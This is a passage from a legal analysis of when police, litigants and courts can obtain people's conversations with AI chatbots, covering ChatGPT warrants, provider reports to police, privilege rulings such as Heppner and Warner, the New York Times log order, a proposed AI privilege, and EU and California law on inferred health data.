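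Investigators used that prompt, an approximate date and the wording of ChatGPT's replies to describe the account they wanted. The warrant required OpenAI to provide the user's name, login details, internet addresses and other records for April 2025. According to Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet.

Suarez and Mieczkowski classify this as a targeted demand, because the police already had one suspect and lacked only his name. Pfefferkorn also considers it properly limited. Few people would have typed the same question and received the same long replies, so the risk of identifying the wrong person was low. By contrast, a demand for everyone who had asked about a street address could cover party guests and a pizza delivery driver as well as an arsonist.

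OpenAI's policy requires government requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". Pfefferkorn points out that a company that can find one account from its prompt could presumably produce a list of many. Google's experience with geofence warrants suggests how fast such demands can multiply. It received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In 2025, it moved Location History onto users' devices and said it could no longer answer these warrants.

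The closest precedents involve search engines. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Denver police investigating a fatal arson used a warrant to ask Google who had searched for the address in the 15 days before the fire. Colorado's Supreme Court recognized a privacy interest in search history under the state constitution. Because searching also involves free expression, the court said judges must examine such warrants with "scrupulous exactitude". It still allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. Pennsylvania's highest court took the opposite view of privacy in *Pennsylvania v. Kurtz* (2025), treating Google searches as information that users voluntarily share.

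Federal courts have also disagreed. In 2024, one appeals court held that geofence warrants are "general warrants", the open-ended kind that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. Kerr argues that a geofence warrant can be valid if it covers a small enough area and a short enough time. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, without choosing between these views.

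Two justices, Jackson and Sotomayor, would have said that at least its later stages were not, because the police had chosen which users to investigate further without asking the magistrate again. A warrant that let officers collect the records of everyone who had asked about a poison, then decide for themselves whose other chats to read, would have the same defect. Kerr's limits are also harder to apply to prompts, which have no equivalent of a 150-meter circle. A judge would have to limit the dates and consider how many innocent people were likely to have typed something similar.

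### Emergency requests

If someone's life is in danger, the police may not have time to get a warrant. The Stored Communications Act allows but does not require a covered provider to disclose content when it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI (2026) uses almost the same test in its policy on government requests. In the second half of 2025, the company received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one.

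The provider has to decide quickly whether the emergency is real and whether the person asking is a police officer. In 2021, Apple and Meta gave customer data to hackers who sent forged emergency requests. OpenAI's figures do not include reasons for its low disclosure rate, which could reflect careful checks or a lack of matching accounts.

### When a provider contacts the police

US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material they become aware of. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026. No general federal law requires a provider to report a user who seems likely to hurt someone, so companies decide for themselves when to report threats of violence.

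In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old in British Columbia, for possible violent activity. Staff reviewed the account and banned it but did not tell the police. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that eight months later, Canadian police alleged that she had killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge before killing herself.

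OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote to the Canadian government that reviewers had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" the company's rules then required. She said OpenAI had since loosened those rules because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a method or a time, and that it would have reported the account under the new criteria. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

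British Columbia sued OpenAI in September for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

The case for reporting users to the police is that banning them warns nobody and leaves them free to open another account, as happened here. In May 2026, OpenAI told the FBI about Darren Zhou, a Florida man who had allegedly spent months describing to ChatGPT how he would rape and murder his former girlfriend. The police found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. Without OpenAI's report, they might not have connected those messages to someone with a detailed plan. Zhou pleaded guilty to charges that included stalking.

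According to the Canadian site SeekYourSounds, OpenAI has said that reporting users too readily can be distressing, for example when police officers arrive at a user's door. Some reported users will have been writing fiction or venting. Murder plans are rare, so most flags for them are likely to be false alarms, and human reviewers have only the text to judge from. Fear of a police visit could also stop people from discussing violent thoughts that they want help with.

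A provider can report a conversation to police without a judge's approval. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a company that searches chats for its own reasons, but it can apply if the company acts as the government's agent. A law that forced providers to scan conversations for signs of violence could therefore face a constitutional challenge that voluntary scanning avoids.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement between July and September 2026 but gave no breakdown. According to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), Anthropic has reported two Claude users to the police within six weeks, one of whom had allegedly threatened its chief executive. Brinsa objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for reporting users.

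Tumbler Ridge is a strong argument against requiring a user to state a time and place before anyone acts. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its looser standard works, because that would require knowing how many of those 200 reports concerned a real danger and how many led police to go to the home of someone who posed none.

### Access in the EU and the UK

Since August 2026, a prosecutor in one EU country has been able to send a European Production Order directly to a provider's establishment or representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. For the content of messages, a judge must issue or approve the order, and the suspected crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The rules cover services for which storing users' data is a defining feature. A chatbot that keeps a searchable history probably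 qualifies, but its maker could argue that storage is secondary to answering questions.

The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that police generally need prior approval from a court or independent authority to access a phone, except in urgent cases. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but it is unclear whether a private chat with an AI system counts as hosted content.

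In the UK, a judge can order an overseas company to produce stored data for a criminal investigation. Under an agreement in force since 2022, British authorities can send orders in serious cases to American providers without going through a US court. These orders cannot target people in the United States. British police can seek permission to demand a password or decryption key, and refusing a valid demand is a crime.

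American authorities can get Europeans' chats too. A US warrant can cover data that an American provider stores abroad. Pervaiz (2026) notes that the Stored Communications Act's provider categories also shape Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which has allowed intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Reading those categories broadly would give Mara more protection from the police in California, but could expose her to more surveillance by US intelligence agencies in Germany.

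### If the police took an interest in Mara

Suppose the other parent tells California police that Mara has threatened to take their child abroad. An officer asks to look through her phone. She can refuse, or agree to show only her messages with the other parent. If she hands over the unlocked phone without setting limits, the officer may open the assistant and see six weeks of questions about custody and the note about depression.

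If she refuses, the police can seek a warrant for the phone or for her account. They can also ask the provider to preserve the account for 90 days while they apply, and deleting the chats once the provider has preserved them would not remove the preserved copy. Her lawyer could argue that the warrant should cover travel plans but not her medical questions. The police would need evidence beyond the other parent's suspicion, but a judge might accept a detailed account of a recent threat.

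Mara's questions about the medicine could also bring her into an unrelated case. If someone in her city had used the same drug to poison a relative, the police might ask the provider to name everyone who had recently asked about its side effects. Mara would be on the list, and her custody dispute might look like a motive.

The provider would probably not call the police over her sleep or low mood. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was not referring cases of self-harm to law enforcement, and its published standard for reports concerns harm to others. But if she wrote at 4 a.m. that she could kill the other parent, software might flag the message, and a reviewer would have to decide whether an exhausted woman meant it. If her sister reported her missing that night, the police could make an emergency request, and the provider could give them her recent chats without a warrant.

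## When an opponent in a lawsuit can get conversations

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant material from the other, including material its owner thought was private. The other parent can therefore ask for Mara's chats without a warrant or any suspicion of a crime. Two old rules protect some of what people tell their lawyers and some of what is prepared for a lawsuit. In 2026, judges began deciding whether these rules cover conversations with an AI system, and they disagreed.

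### How discovery works

In federal court, a party can ask for anything relevant to a claim or defense, as long as the request is proportionate to the case and no privilege applies. State rules are broadly similar. The usual method is a written request for documents, including electronic records. The recipient must search everything under her control and hand over whatever fits the request, even if it hurts her case. Mara can open and export her chats, so they are under her control even though the provider stores them. The other parent's lawyer can also question her under oath about which AI systems she uses and what she asked them.

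People must keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. If someone deletes chats to keep them from an opponent, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume the chats were unfavorable. A person who switches to temporary chats during a dispute may have to explain why.

Judges can limit the intrusion by restricting a request to certain dates or subjects, reading disputed material privately before ruling on it, or issuing a protective order that controls who may see it. Material that one side hands over does not automatically become public. If it does, it is usually because a lawyer filed it with the court or used it at a hearing.

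An opponent can also subpoena the provider. But courts generally read the Stored Communications Act as barring a covered company from disclosing the contents of messages in response to a civil subpoena, unless the user consents. Whether the Act covers AI companies is unsettled. Asking the user for the conversations is simpler, because the Act does not excuse her from handing over her own records.

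### Privilege and work product

Attorney–client privilege protects what a client and a lawyer tell each other in confidence to get or give legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, so Mara could not hide her sleeplessness by telling her lawyer about it. A client who voluntarily shows such a communication to an outsider usually loses the privilege.

Work product is material that someone prepares because of a lawsuit, such as notes on a witness or a draft argument. The Supreme Court recognized this protection in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), so that lawyers could think through a case without expecting their opponents to read what they wrote. The protection is harder to lose than privilege, because showing the material to an outsider normally ends it only if the outsider is an adversary or is likely to pass the material to one. But it is also less absolute than privilege, because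 an opponent can sometimes get work product by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to obtain the same information elsewhere. Courts protect a lawyer's own opinions more strongly.

Neither rule protects a conversation just because it is intimate. Mara's questions about her medicine would be protected only if she had asked them to get legal advice or to prepare her case.

### Heppner's 31 documents

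Bradley Heppner already had lawyers when he learned in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation. Without telling them, he used Claude to write reports on the charges he expected and how he might answer them. He included some information from his lawyers in what he typed, and later gave them the reports. FBI agents found about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they searched his home in November. The prosecutors agreed not to read them until a judge decided whether they were protected.

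Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the prosecutors from the bench on February 10, 2026, and published his reasons on February 17. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, gave three grounds for refusing attorney–client privilege:

- Claude is not a lawyer, which he considered enough to decide the matter.
- The exchanges were not confidential. Under the privacy policy Heppner had accepted, Anthropic collected prompts and replies, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including regulators.
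- Heppner did not use Claude to obtain legal advice. Rakoff called this a closer question, because the lawyers said Heppner had meant to discuss the results with them. But they had not asked him to use Claude, and Claude itself disclaims giving legal advice.

Heppner did not make the documents privileged by sending them to his lawyers afterward. If he had, a client could protect any damaging document by mailing a copy to a law firm. Rakoff added in a footnote that Heppner had given up the privilege over anything his lawyers told him that he then typed into Claude.

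The second ground has attracted the most doubt. In a memo on the ruling, the law firm Paul, Weiss points out that many organizations outside the AI industry reserve a similar right to disclose data to regulators and others. Clients email their lawyers through such companies every day. The point about training is also doubtful, since for most of 2025 Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had sent feedback. *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (Mukhi, Kolodner and colleagues, 2026) lists other facts the court did not address, such as whether Heppner had opted out of training and whether anyone at Anthropic would ever have read his chats.

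Rakoff refused work product protection because Heppner's lawyers had neither written the documents nor asked for them. The lawyers conceded that the documents did not reflect their strategy at the time, although the documents affected it later. In Rakoff's view, the doctrine exists to protect a lawyer's thinking, so it does not cover what a client writes alone. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls this part of the ruling surprising.

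Under a federal rule, prosecutors cannot use pretrial discovery to get papers that a defendant makes for his own defense. Rakoff held that the rule did not apply, because agents had seized Heppner's documents under a warrant and nobody had asked him to produce them.

He left open the possibility that Claude might have counted as something like a lawyer's agent if Heppner's lawyers had told Heppner to use it. The idea comes from *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which an appeals court extended privilege to an accountant who was helping a law firm understand its client's affairs.

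### Four rulings for the user

On the day of Rakoff's bench ruling, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion. Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer, Gilbarco, and had been representing herself since her lawyers withdrew. Gilbarco demanded everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit. She replied that the company "cannot discover what I think", according to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*.

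In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Patti (2026) denied Gilbarco's request for Warner's ChatGPT conversations. He wrote that the request was late and had little to do with the case, and that the chats were protected as work product in any event. Using ChatGPT had not waived that protection, he reasoned, because AI programs are "tools, not persons" and Warner had shown nothing to an adversary.

In the same order, Patti required Warner to sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor. Her ChatGPT conversations stayed private because she had used them to prepare her case. The protection did not depend on how personal they were, so it would not have covered conversations in which she only told ChatGPT how she felt.

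Archie Morgan, who was also representing himself in a suit against a former employer, won a similar ruling in Colorado on March 30. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) relied on the text of the federal civil rule, which covers material that a party prepares as well as material that a lawyer prepares. She also argued people can reasonably expect some privacy from an AI system even though they know a company stores their words. Most electronic communication passes through a company's servers, and chatbots encourage people to confide in them.

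Morgan still had to name any AI tool into which he had put the company's confidential documents. Dominguez Braswell also barred both sides from entering such documents into an AI system unless a contract prohibited the provider from training on them, allowed it to disclose them only as needed to run the service, and required it to delete them on request. She recognized that this ruled out most free and cheap tools, and that Morgan was less able than the company to pay for a better one.

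In June, two state courts followed. Kris Tate, an executive whose company was suing in the Texas Business Court, had discussed the case with ChatGPT on his own, although the company had lawyers. Judge Grant Dorfman read the conversations privately and ruled on June 3 that most were work product. The law firm Foley reports that he ordered the company to hand over certain pages that did not qualify. He also required a list of every document from the lawsuit that Tate had put into ChatGPT. Minerva26's *Your Protective Order Wasn’t Written for ChatGPT* (2026) notes that such a list can show an opponent which documents the other side considered important.

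A day later, in *Assini v Hayward*, a New York judge quashed a subpoena seeking chats from OpenAI itself (Fischer, 2026). The plaintiffs in a business dispute wanted the prompts and replies that John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer, had used to write his court papers, along with any that mentioned the plaintiffs or the case. The judge found the reasoning in *Morgan* persuasive. New York protects only material prepared solely for litigation, so a chat that mixed legal questions with complaints about insomnia might not qualify. An opponent can also overcome the protection by showing substantial need.

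### Which differences matter

| Case | Who used the AI | Kind of case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | Defendant with lawyers, acting on his own | Federal criminal | No protection |
| *Warner* | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Federal civil | Protected |
| *Morgan* | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Federal civil | Protected, but he had to name the tool |
| *Tate* | Executive of a company with lawyers, acting on his own | Texas civil | Mostly protected, but the company had to list the documents he entered |
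| *Assini* | Defendant without a lawyer | New York civil | Subpoena to OpenAI quashed |

Baker Botts' *AI On Trial* (2026) compares the three federal rulings and finds that the results depend mostly on factors unrelated to the technology, such as whether the user had a lawyer. Having a lawyer makes a difference because someone who represents herself does the lawyer's job, so her notes fit the purpose of work-product protection even on Rakoff's narrow view of it. New England Biz Law Update (2026) reports that several courts considering users without lawyers have reached the same conclusion.

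It does not explain *Tate*. Tate and Heppner both had lawyers, and both used an AI system without being asked to, but they got opposite results. Minerva26 attributes the difference to the Texas rule, which protects material prepared "by or for a party", and warns that a claim based on the same facts would probably fail in federal court. But the federal civil rule also covers documents prepared by or for a party, so someone who had a lawyer but used ChatGPT on their own would have a good argument in a federal civil case too.

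She might still lose before a judge who agreed with Rakoff. Rakoff declined to follow *Shih v. Petal Card*, an earlier civil case that protected a party's own litigation material without requiring a lawyer's direction. He objected that such a rule loses sight of the doctrine's purpose, and that objection applies as much to civil cases as to criminal ones. In *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) attribute the conflict mostly to differing circumstances. But Foley says Dorfman expressly rejected Rakoff's reasoning, and the two judges seem to disagree about whether the law protects a client's own thinking or only a lawyer's.

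### A tool or a third party?

The judges also disagree about whether typing something to an AI system amounts to telling an outsider. Rakoff thought Heppner had done so when he typed into Claude, while Patti thought Warner had used a piece of software.

Calling the AI a tool makes sense because normally nobody at the company reads the conversations. Writing notes for a lawyer in an online word processor also puts them on a company's servers, yet few people would say that this discloses them to anyone. Rakoff answered that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either. That is true, but it doesn't address the harder case of whether using the software destroys the privilege of notes that would have been privileged on paper.

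Unlike a word processor, an AI system answers its user. NDNY-FCBA's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, an article from a federal bar association in New York State, defends Rakoff's ruling on that ground. A user may ask the system for judgment, follow its advice and tell it more in reply to its questions, much as she would with a knowledgeable friend, and telling a friend about a lawyer's advice usually ends attorney-client privilege.

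Whether Claude counts as a third party matters less for work product, because Claude is not an adversary and the usual test for waiver is whether the material went to an adversary or became much more likely to reach one. In *Heppner*, Rakoff held that the documents had never been work product, and his footnote on waiver concerned privileged information from the lawyers. He did not hold, as Foley's summary says, that sharing work product with an AI system waives the protection.

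### Appeals and later rulings

None of the five rulings comes from an appeals court or binds other judges. *Warner* and *Morgan* are orders by magistrate judges, which a district judge can review, and *Tate* is a brief entry in the court's minutes.

An appeals court may review *Heppner*. A jury convicted Heppner of fraud in May 2026. *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the court postponed his October sentencing without setting a new date, and that he is said to be planning an appeal. The appeal might not settle the privilege question. If the Claude documents played little part in the trial, the appeals court could find that any mistake about them did not affect the verdict. Law360's *USA v. Heppner* reports that Rakoff himself suggested the documents could cause problems if the prosecutors used them at trial.

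The same Manhattan court may soon have to consider the question again, because the judge who let prosecutors obtain Richard Kim's ChatGPT records left him free to claim privilege over particular items.

Expert witnesses have less protection than parties. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, a court held that an expert's prompts were open to discovery as part of the method behind the expert's opinion, according to Minerva26. The foundation has objected to the order. An opponent has a stronger claim to see how an expert reached a conclusion than to read a party's private notes, because the expert will ask the court to rely on that conclusion.

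### 20 million strangers' conversations

Parties to a lawsuit can also obtain the chats of people who aren't involved in it. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied its articles to train models and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. To learn how often ChatGPT did so in ordinary use, the newspaper and other publishers needed to see what it had told its users.

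On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on June 26. The order covered consumer accounts but exempted Enterprise and Edu accounts and API customers with zero data retention.

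OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on September 26, under an agreement that Wang approved in October, but the company still had to keep the chats it had already set aside. For about four and a half months, chats that users deleted disappeared from their accounts, but OpenAI kept copies for the lawsuit.

The publishers then sought 120 million of the older conversations but settled for the 20 million that OpenAI proposed, a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant. On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. Conversations that did not reproduce any articles could still matter, because they might help OpenAI show that most uses of ChatGPT were legitimate. Stein upheld the order on January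 5, 2026.

Both judges accepted that users had an interest in privacy but thought the safeguards were adequate. The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held. OpenAI first had to remove names, contact details and similar information from the sample, and a protective order limited who could read it.

De-identification is the weaker of these last two safeguards. As with human review, the details in a conversation can identify someone even after her name is removed, so her privacy depends largely on whether the lawyers and experts who receive the logs obey the protective order. Mara's chats are too recent to be in the sample, but the judges' reasoning wouldn't rule out a similar order covering chats from 2026.

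In *Heppner*, Rakoff cited Stein's January order for the view that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations they voluntarily disclose to an AI platform. But Stein was considering anonymous logs that a few people would read under restrictions. Reading a named defendant's chats to prosecute him is a much greater intrusion, so the order gives *Heppner* limited support.

### Should there be an AI privilege?

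The preservation order led Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to propose a new privilege in June 2025. He argued that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. In interviews that summer, he said that people, particularly young people, were using ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach. He said it was wrong that a court could demand these conversations when the law would protect them if they were with a human therapist. By September, he was lobbying for the idea in Washington.

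The closest precedent is *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Mary Lu Redmond, an Illinois police officer, shot and killed a man, and his family sued her. They learned that she had since attended about 50 counseling sessions with a licensed social worker, and they demanded the notes. Redmond and the social worker refused. The trial judge told the jury it could assume the notes were unfavorable, and the jury awarded the family $545,000.

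The Supreme Court sided with Redmond, 7–2. Federal courts may recognize new privileges "in the light of reason and experience", and the Court reasoned that therapy works only if patients speak frankly, which the fear of disclosure would stop them from doing. It also said that the public benefits when people can get treatment, and that courts would lose little evidence because, without a privilege, patients would never make many of the damaging statements. The Court also noted that all 50 states already had some form of psychotherapist privilege. It included social workers partly because poorer people often go to them instead of psychiatrists.

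Some of this carries over to AI. People who cannot afford a therapist now turn to chatbots, and many of them discuss things they would not want a court to read. But the argument about lost evidence is harder to make, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to AI systems without a privilege, and a new one would conceal conversations that courts can now use. Supporters could answer that people are frank partly because they don't know courts can get these conversations, and that they may become more guarded as they learn of cases like R.K.C.'s. The case for a privilege depends heavily on how many would, which nobody yet knows.

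Opponents of a privilege for AI conversations also say that an AI system has no professional duties. Rakoff quotes *Against an AI Privilege* (2025), an essay by the law professor Ira Robbins, which argues that every recognized privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. A therapist can lose her license for gossiping about a patient, but ChatGPT has no license, and the company behind it may use the conversation for training or advertising.

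This objection is strong against the privilege Altman described, but a legislature could attach duties to the provider. The privilege might apply only if the company had agreed not to train on the conversation, not to use it for advertising, and to limit human review. Existing privileges also don't all involve a professional, since spouses have one. However, usefulness and intimacy alone have never been enough to create a privilege. Justice Scalia observed in his *Jaffee* dissent that people get more comfort from their mothers than from therapists, and that no court protects what they tell their mothers.

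A third objection is that OpenAI itself could benefit from the privilege, which it proposed while resisting a demand for evidence against it. Families who sue AI companies over a suicide or a violent act depend on chat logs to show what the system told the user. If a provider could invoke the privilege, it could use its users' privacy to withhold evidence of its own mistakes.

The usual answer is that the privilege should belong to the user, as it belongs to the patient in therapy, so that a user, or her family after her death, could release the chats. But this would not deal with cases like the Times's, where it would be impossible to ask millions of users for permission. Legislators would have to decide whether courts could still order de-identified samples. Allowing this would permit the same production of logs that OpenAI fought, while forbidding it would give OpenAI a defense in many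 lawsuits about how its product behaves.

A narrower privilege would avoid some of these problems. Courts could develop Rakoff's suggestion and protect conversations with an AI system that a lawyer or doctor has told someone to use. Legislators could limit a privilege to services offered as therapy, using a definition like the one in Utah's chatbot law. That limit would make the privilege easier to apply, but it would exclude people who, like Mara, talk about their mood to a general assistant.

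Another option is a qualified privilege for conversations about health. A judge would read them privately and release them only if the opponent had a strong need and no other source. The Court in *Jaffee* rejected that kind of balancing because patients could not know in advance whether their words would be protected. That concern matters less here because most chatbot users would otherwise have no privilege. This design seems the most practical of those discussed here because judges already do something similar when they review disputed chats in private.

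Lawmakers have mostly focused on other matters, such as chatbot safety. In *Heppner* and the four rulings that favored users, the judges applied existing rules.

### Mara's custody case

Mara's dispute would be in a California family court, where the judge decides what is best for the child. The other parent could argue that her sleep, mood and medicine affect how well she can care for the child. That is probably enough to make some of her chats relevant. But California's constitutional right to privacy also applies between private parties, so the judge would have to weigh the need for the chats against the intrusion. The judge could limit the request to, say, messages about her health in the past three months.

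| What the other parent wants | Mara's best argument | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chats about waking and side effects | Privacy, and little connection to her parenting | She may have to hand over some of them |
| Custody questions she asked on her own | Work product | Uncertain, because she has a lawyer who did not ask for them |
| Chats her lawyer told her to have | The AI acted as the lawyer's agent | A better chance, though the argument is largely untested |
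| The note that she "may be depressed" | Privacy, and the note is unreliable | She may have to hand it over, but can challenge its value |

The rulings from Michigan, Colorado, Texas and New York help Mara less than they might seem to, because California's statute protects an attorney's work product, while the federal and Texas rules also mention a party's own. A California appeals court extended the protection in 1999 to people who represent themselves. Mara has a lawyer but typed her questions alone, which puts her closer to Heppner than to Warner.

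The note could do Mara more harm than its accuracy justifies. A judge should give little weight to a model's guess, especially one that might rest on questions about her sister's medicine. But the other parent's lawyer could use it to question Mara under oath about her moods, or to ask the judge to appoint an expert to evaluate her.

Mara would be in a much stronger position if she had told a therapist the same things. California has a psychotherapist privilege, and its appeals courts have held that a parent does not give it up merely by contesting custody. Her conversations with a general AI assistant have no such protection, and the state's judges could not create one because California law leaves new privileges to the legislature.

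In Germany, the other parent would have no comparable right to demand Mara's chats. German civil procedure has no general discovery stage, and in custody cases the family court gathers the evidence itself. The judge would normally hear both parents, consult the youth welfare office and, if necessary, appoint an expert. The other parent could still show the judge any chats they already had, for example from a shared tablet, and Mara would have to argue that the court should not use them.

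## Whether inferences about a user's mind are legally protected

The note that Mara "may be depressed" could hurt her in a custody case even if it is wrong. EU law treats it as her personal data and very probably as health data, which a company needs a special justification to hold. California law treats it as her personal information and lets her see it. In both places, she would struggle to prove that a guess about her mood is wrong, and few rules stop a company from making such a guess from typed text.

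### Opinions and assessments as personal data

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has twice considered whether personal data includes other people's judgments about a person. Both cases arose under an older directive that defined personal data in almost the same way as the GDPR.

In *YS and Others* (2014), people who had applied to live in the Netherlands wanted to see an internal document in which an official had analyzed their cases. The Court of Justice held that the legal analysis was not personal data, as Mondaq's *Court of Justice rules on the definition of personal data* reports, although the facts about the applicants in the same document were. Applicants could therefore use data protection law to check those facts, but not the official's legal reasoning.

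The other case involved Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed the same exam four times. He asked the accountancy institute for everything it held about him, and it sent 17 documents but not his exam script. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. It said personal data includes "opinions and assessments" that relate to a person through their content, purpose or effect. The examiner's comments described Nowak's performance, served to evaluate him and could affect his career.

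The note about Mara passes the same test. It describes her mood, exists to tailor the assistant's answers to her, and changes those answers. PANELFIT's *Personal data*, a guide to EU data protection law, says information does not have to be "true or proven" to be personal data, so the note can qualify even if it is wrong. The note describes Mara herself, unlike the official's analysis in *YS*, which concerned how the law applied to an applicant. The judges in *Nowak* also said that the same information can relate to several people. If the assistant saved a note that Mara's son was anxious about the hearing, that note would be his personal data as well as hers.

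The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to create a profile of a consumer's "preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, predispositions, behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". A state legislator later asked whether consumers could see inferences that a business had generated itself. The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022) concluded that they could, under two conditions. The business must have drawn the inference from the kinds of information the statute lists, which include almost everything a company might hold. It must also have used the inference to create a profile, which the opinion interprets as predicting a significant characteristic of the person.

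The California Attorney General has said that an inference a business makes itself can count as "collected" information, because the statute covers information collected "about" a consumer, not only information collected from her. Courts do not have to follow such opinions but usually give them weight.

### When an inference counts as health data

A company cannot rely on legitimate interests to process health data or other special category data. It needs one of the GDPR's specific exceptions, so the rules for using a guess about someone's health depend on whether the guess counts as health data.

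*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) described a disagreement among lawyers over when ordinary data becomes legally sensitive. Some thought it did so only if a company intended to infer something sensitive from it. On this view, a pizzeria that delivered to a drug treatment center would not hold health data unless it tried to work out which customers were ill. Some also thought the data had to be a reliable basis for the inference. Wachter and Mittelstadt objected that a company can treat someone differently because of a false belief. A reliability test would therefore give the least protection to the people the company was wrong about.

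Three later rulings mostly support them. The 2022 ruling in case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of private interests online, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the names were not inherently sensitive, but a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation from them. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* quotes the Court's test, which covers data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information".

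In *Case C-252/21* (2023), the CJEU ruled on Meta's dispute with the German competition authority. Meta had linked users' Facebook accounts to their visits to other websites and apps, some of which related to sensitive subjects. The Court held that the special rules for sensitive data apply if such processing allows sensitive information to be revealed about the user "or any other natural person". It said it did not matter whether the information was correct or whether Meta was trying to obtain it.

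The third ruling, *Lindenapotheke* (2024), involved a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. The Court held that customers' orders were health data even when the medicines did not need a prescription. Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops* quotes the Court as saying that this holds even if the medicines are meant for the customers only "with a certain degree of probability". According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription medicines and the GDPR*, information counts as health data if it links an identifiable person to a product and what the product treats.

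Mara's question about side effects creates much the same link. If the medicine is her sister's, the chat may reveal the sister's health instead, and the special rules could still apply. The word "may" in the note does not exempt it either, because the Court did not require certainty.

The rulings also apply to more than the note. If data that allow a sensitive inference are themselves sensitive, six weeks of messages about sleep, medicine and distress are probably health data even if the assistant never saves a conclusion. The Court has not said how probable an inference must be for the data to count as sensitive. A single message sent at 4 a.m. is very weak evidence about anyone's health, and if that were enough, most data would be special category data. Wachter and Mittelstadt expected this problem and concluded that the distinction between sensitive and ordinary data was breaking down.

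A provider that keeps Mara's note in Germany therefore needs one of the exceptions, most likely explicit consent. Accepting general terms is unlikely to be enough, because explicit consent requires a clear statement about the particular use. The exception for information that people have manifestly made public does not cover a private chat. The provider's right to keep the note is doubtful unless Mara has separately agreed to let it use her health information.

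American states differ on inferred health data. California does not generally require companies to get permission before using it. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from other data, including through machine learning. The Act defines "collect" to include inferring, so its consent requirement extends to inferring that a user is depressed. Nevada also includes inferred data in its definition of consumer health data.

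### Seeing, correcting and deleting a guess

Companies sometimes argue that their inferences are trade secrets. The California Attorney General distinguishes between the algorithm, which may be secret, and its conclusion about a particular person, which the company must normally disclose. A company that refuses to disclose it must explain why, and a blanket claim that the information is proprietary is not enough. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the CJEU ruled that a company relying on trade secrets must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides what the person may see. That case concerned automated decisions, so it gives weaker support for access to a chatbot's notes.

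People have a harder time correcting a company's guess about them than seeing it. Under the GDPR's accuracy principle, companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, and people can also demand correction. But in *Nowak*, the CJEU said accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A wrong exam answer is not inaccurate data, because its purpose is to show what the candidate knew. An examiner's comments would be inaccurate if someone had mixed up two scripts, or if the comments did not reflect what the examiner thought.

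Whether Mara's note is accurate depends on its purpose. If it is meant to record the model's guess, it is accurate even if she is well, but if it is meant to inform the assistant about her, it is inaccurate when it misleads the assistant. The second purpose fits how memory works, because the system treats saved notes as information about the user. A provider could still argue that nobody can disprove that someone "may" be depressed. But a note too vague to be wrong is also of little use to the assistant, which weakens the case for keeping it.

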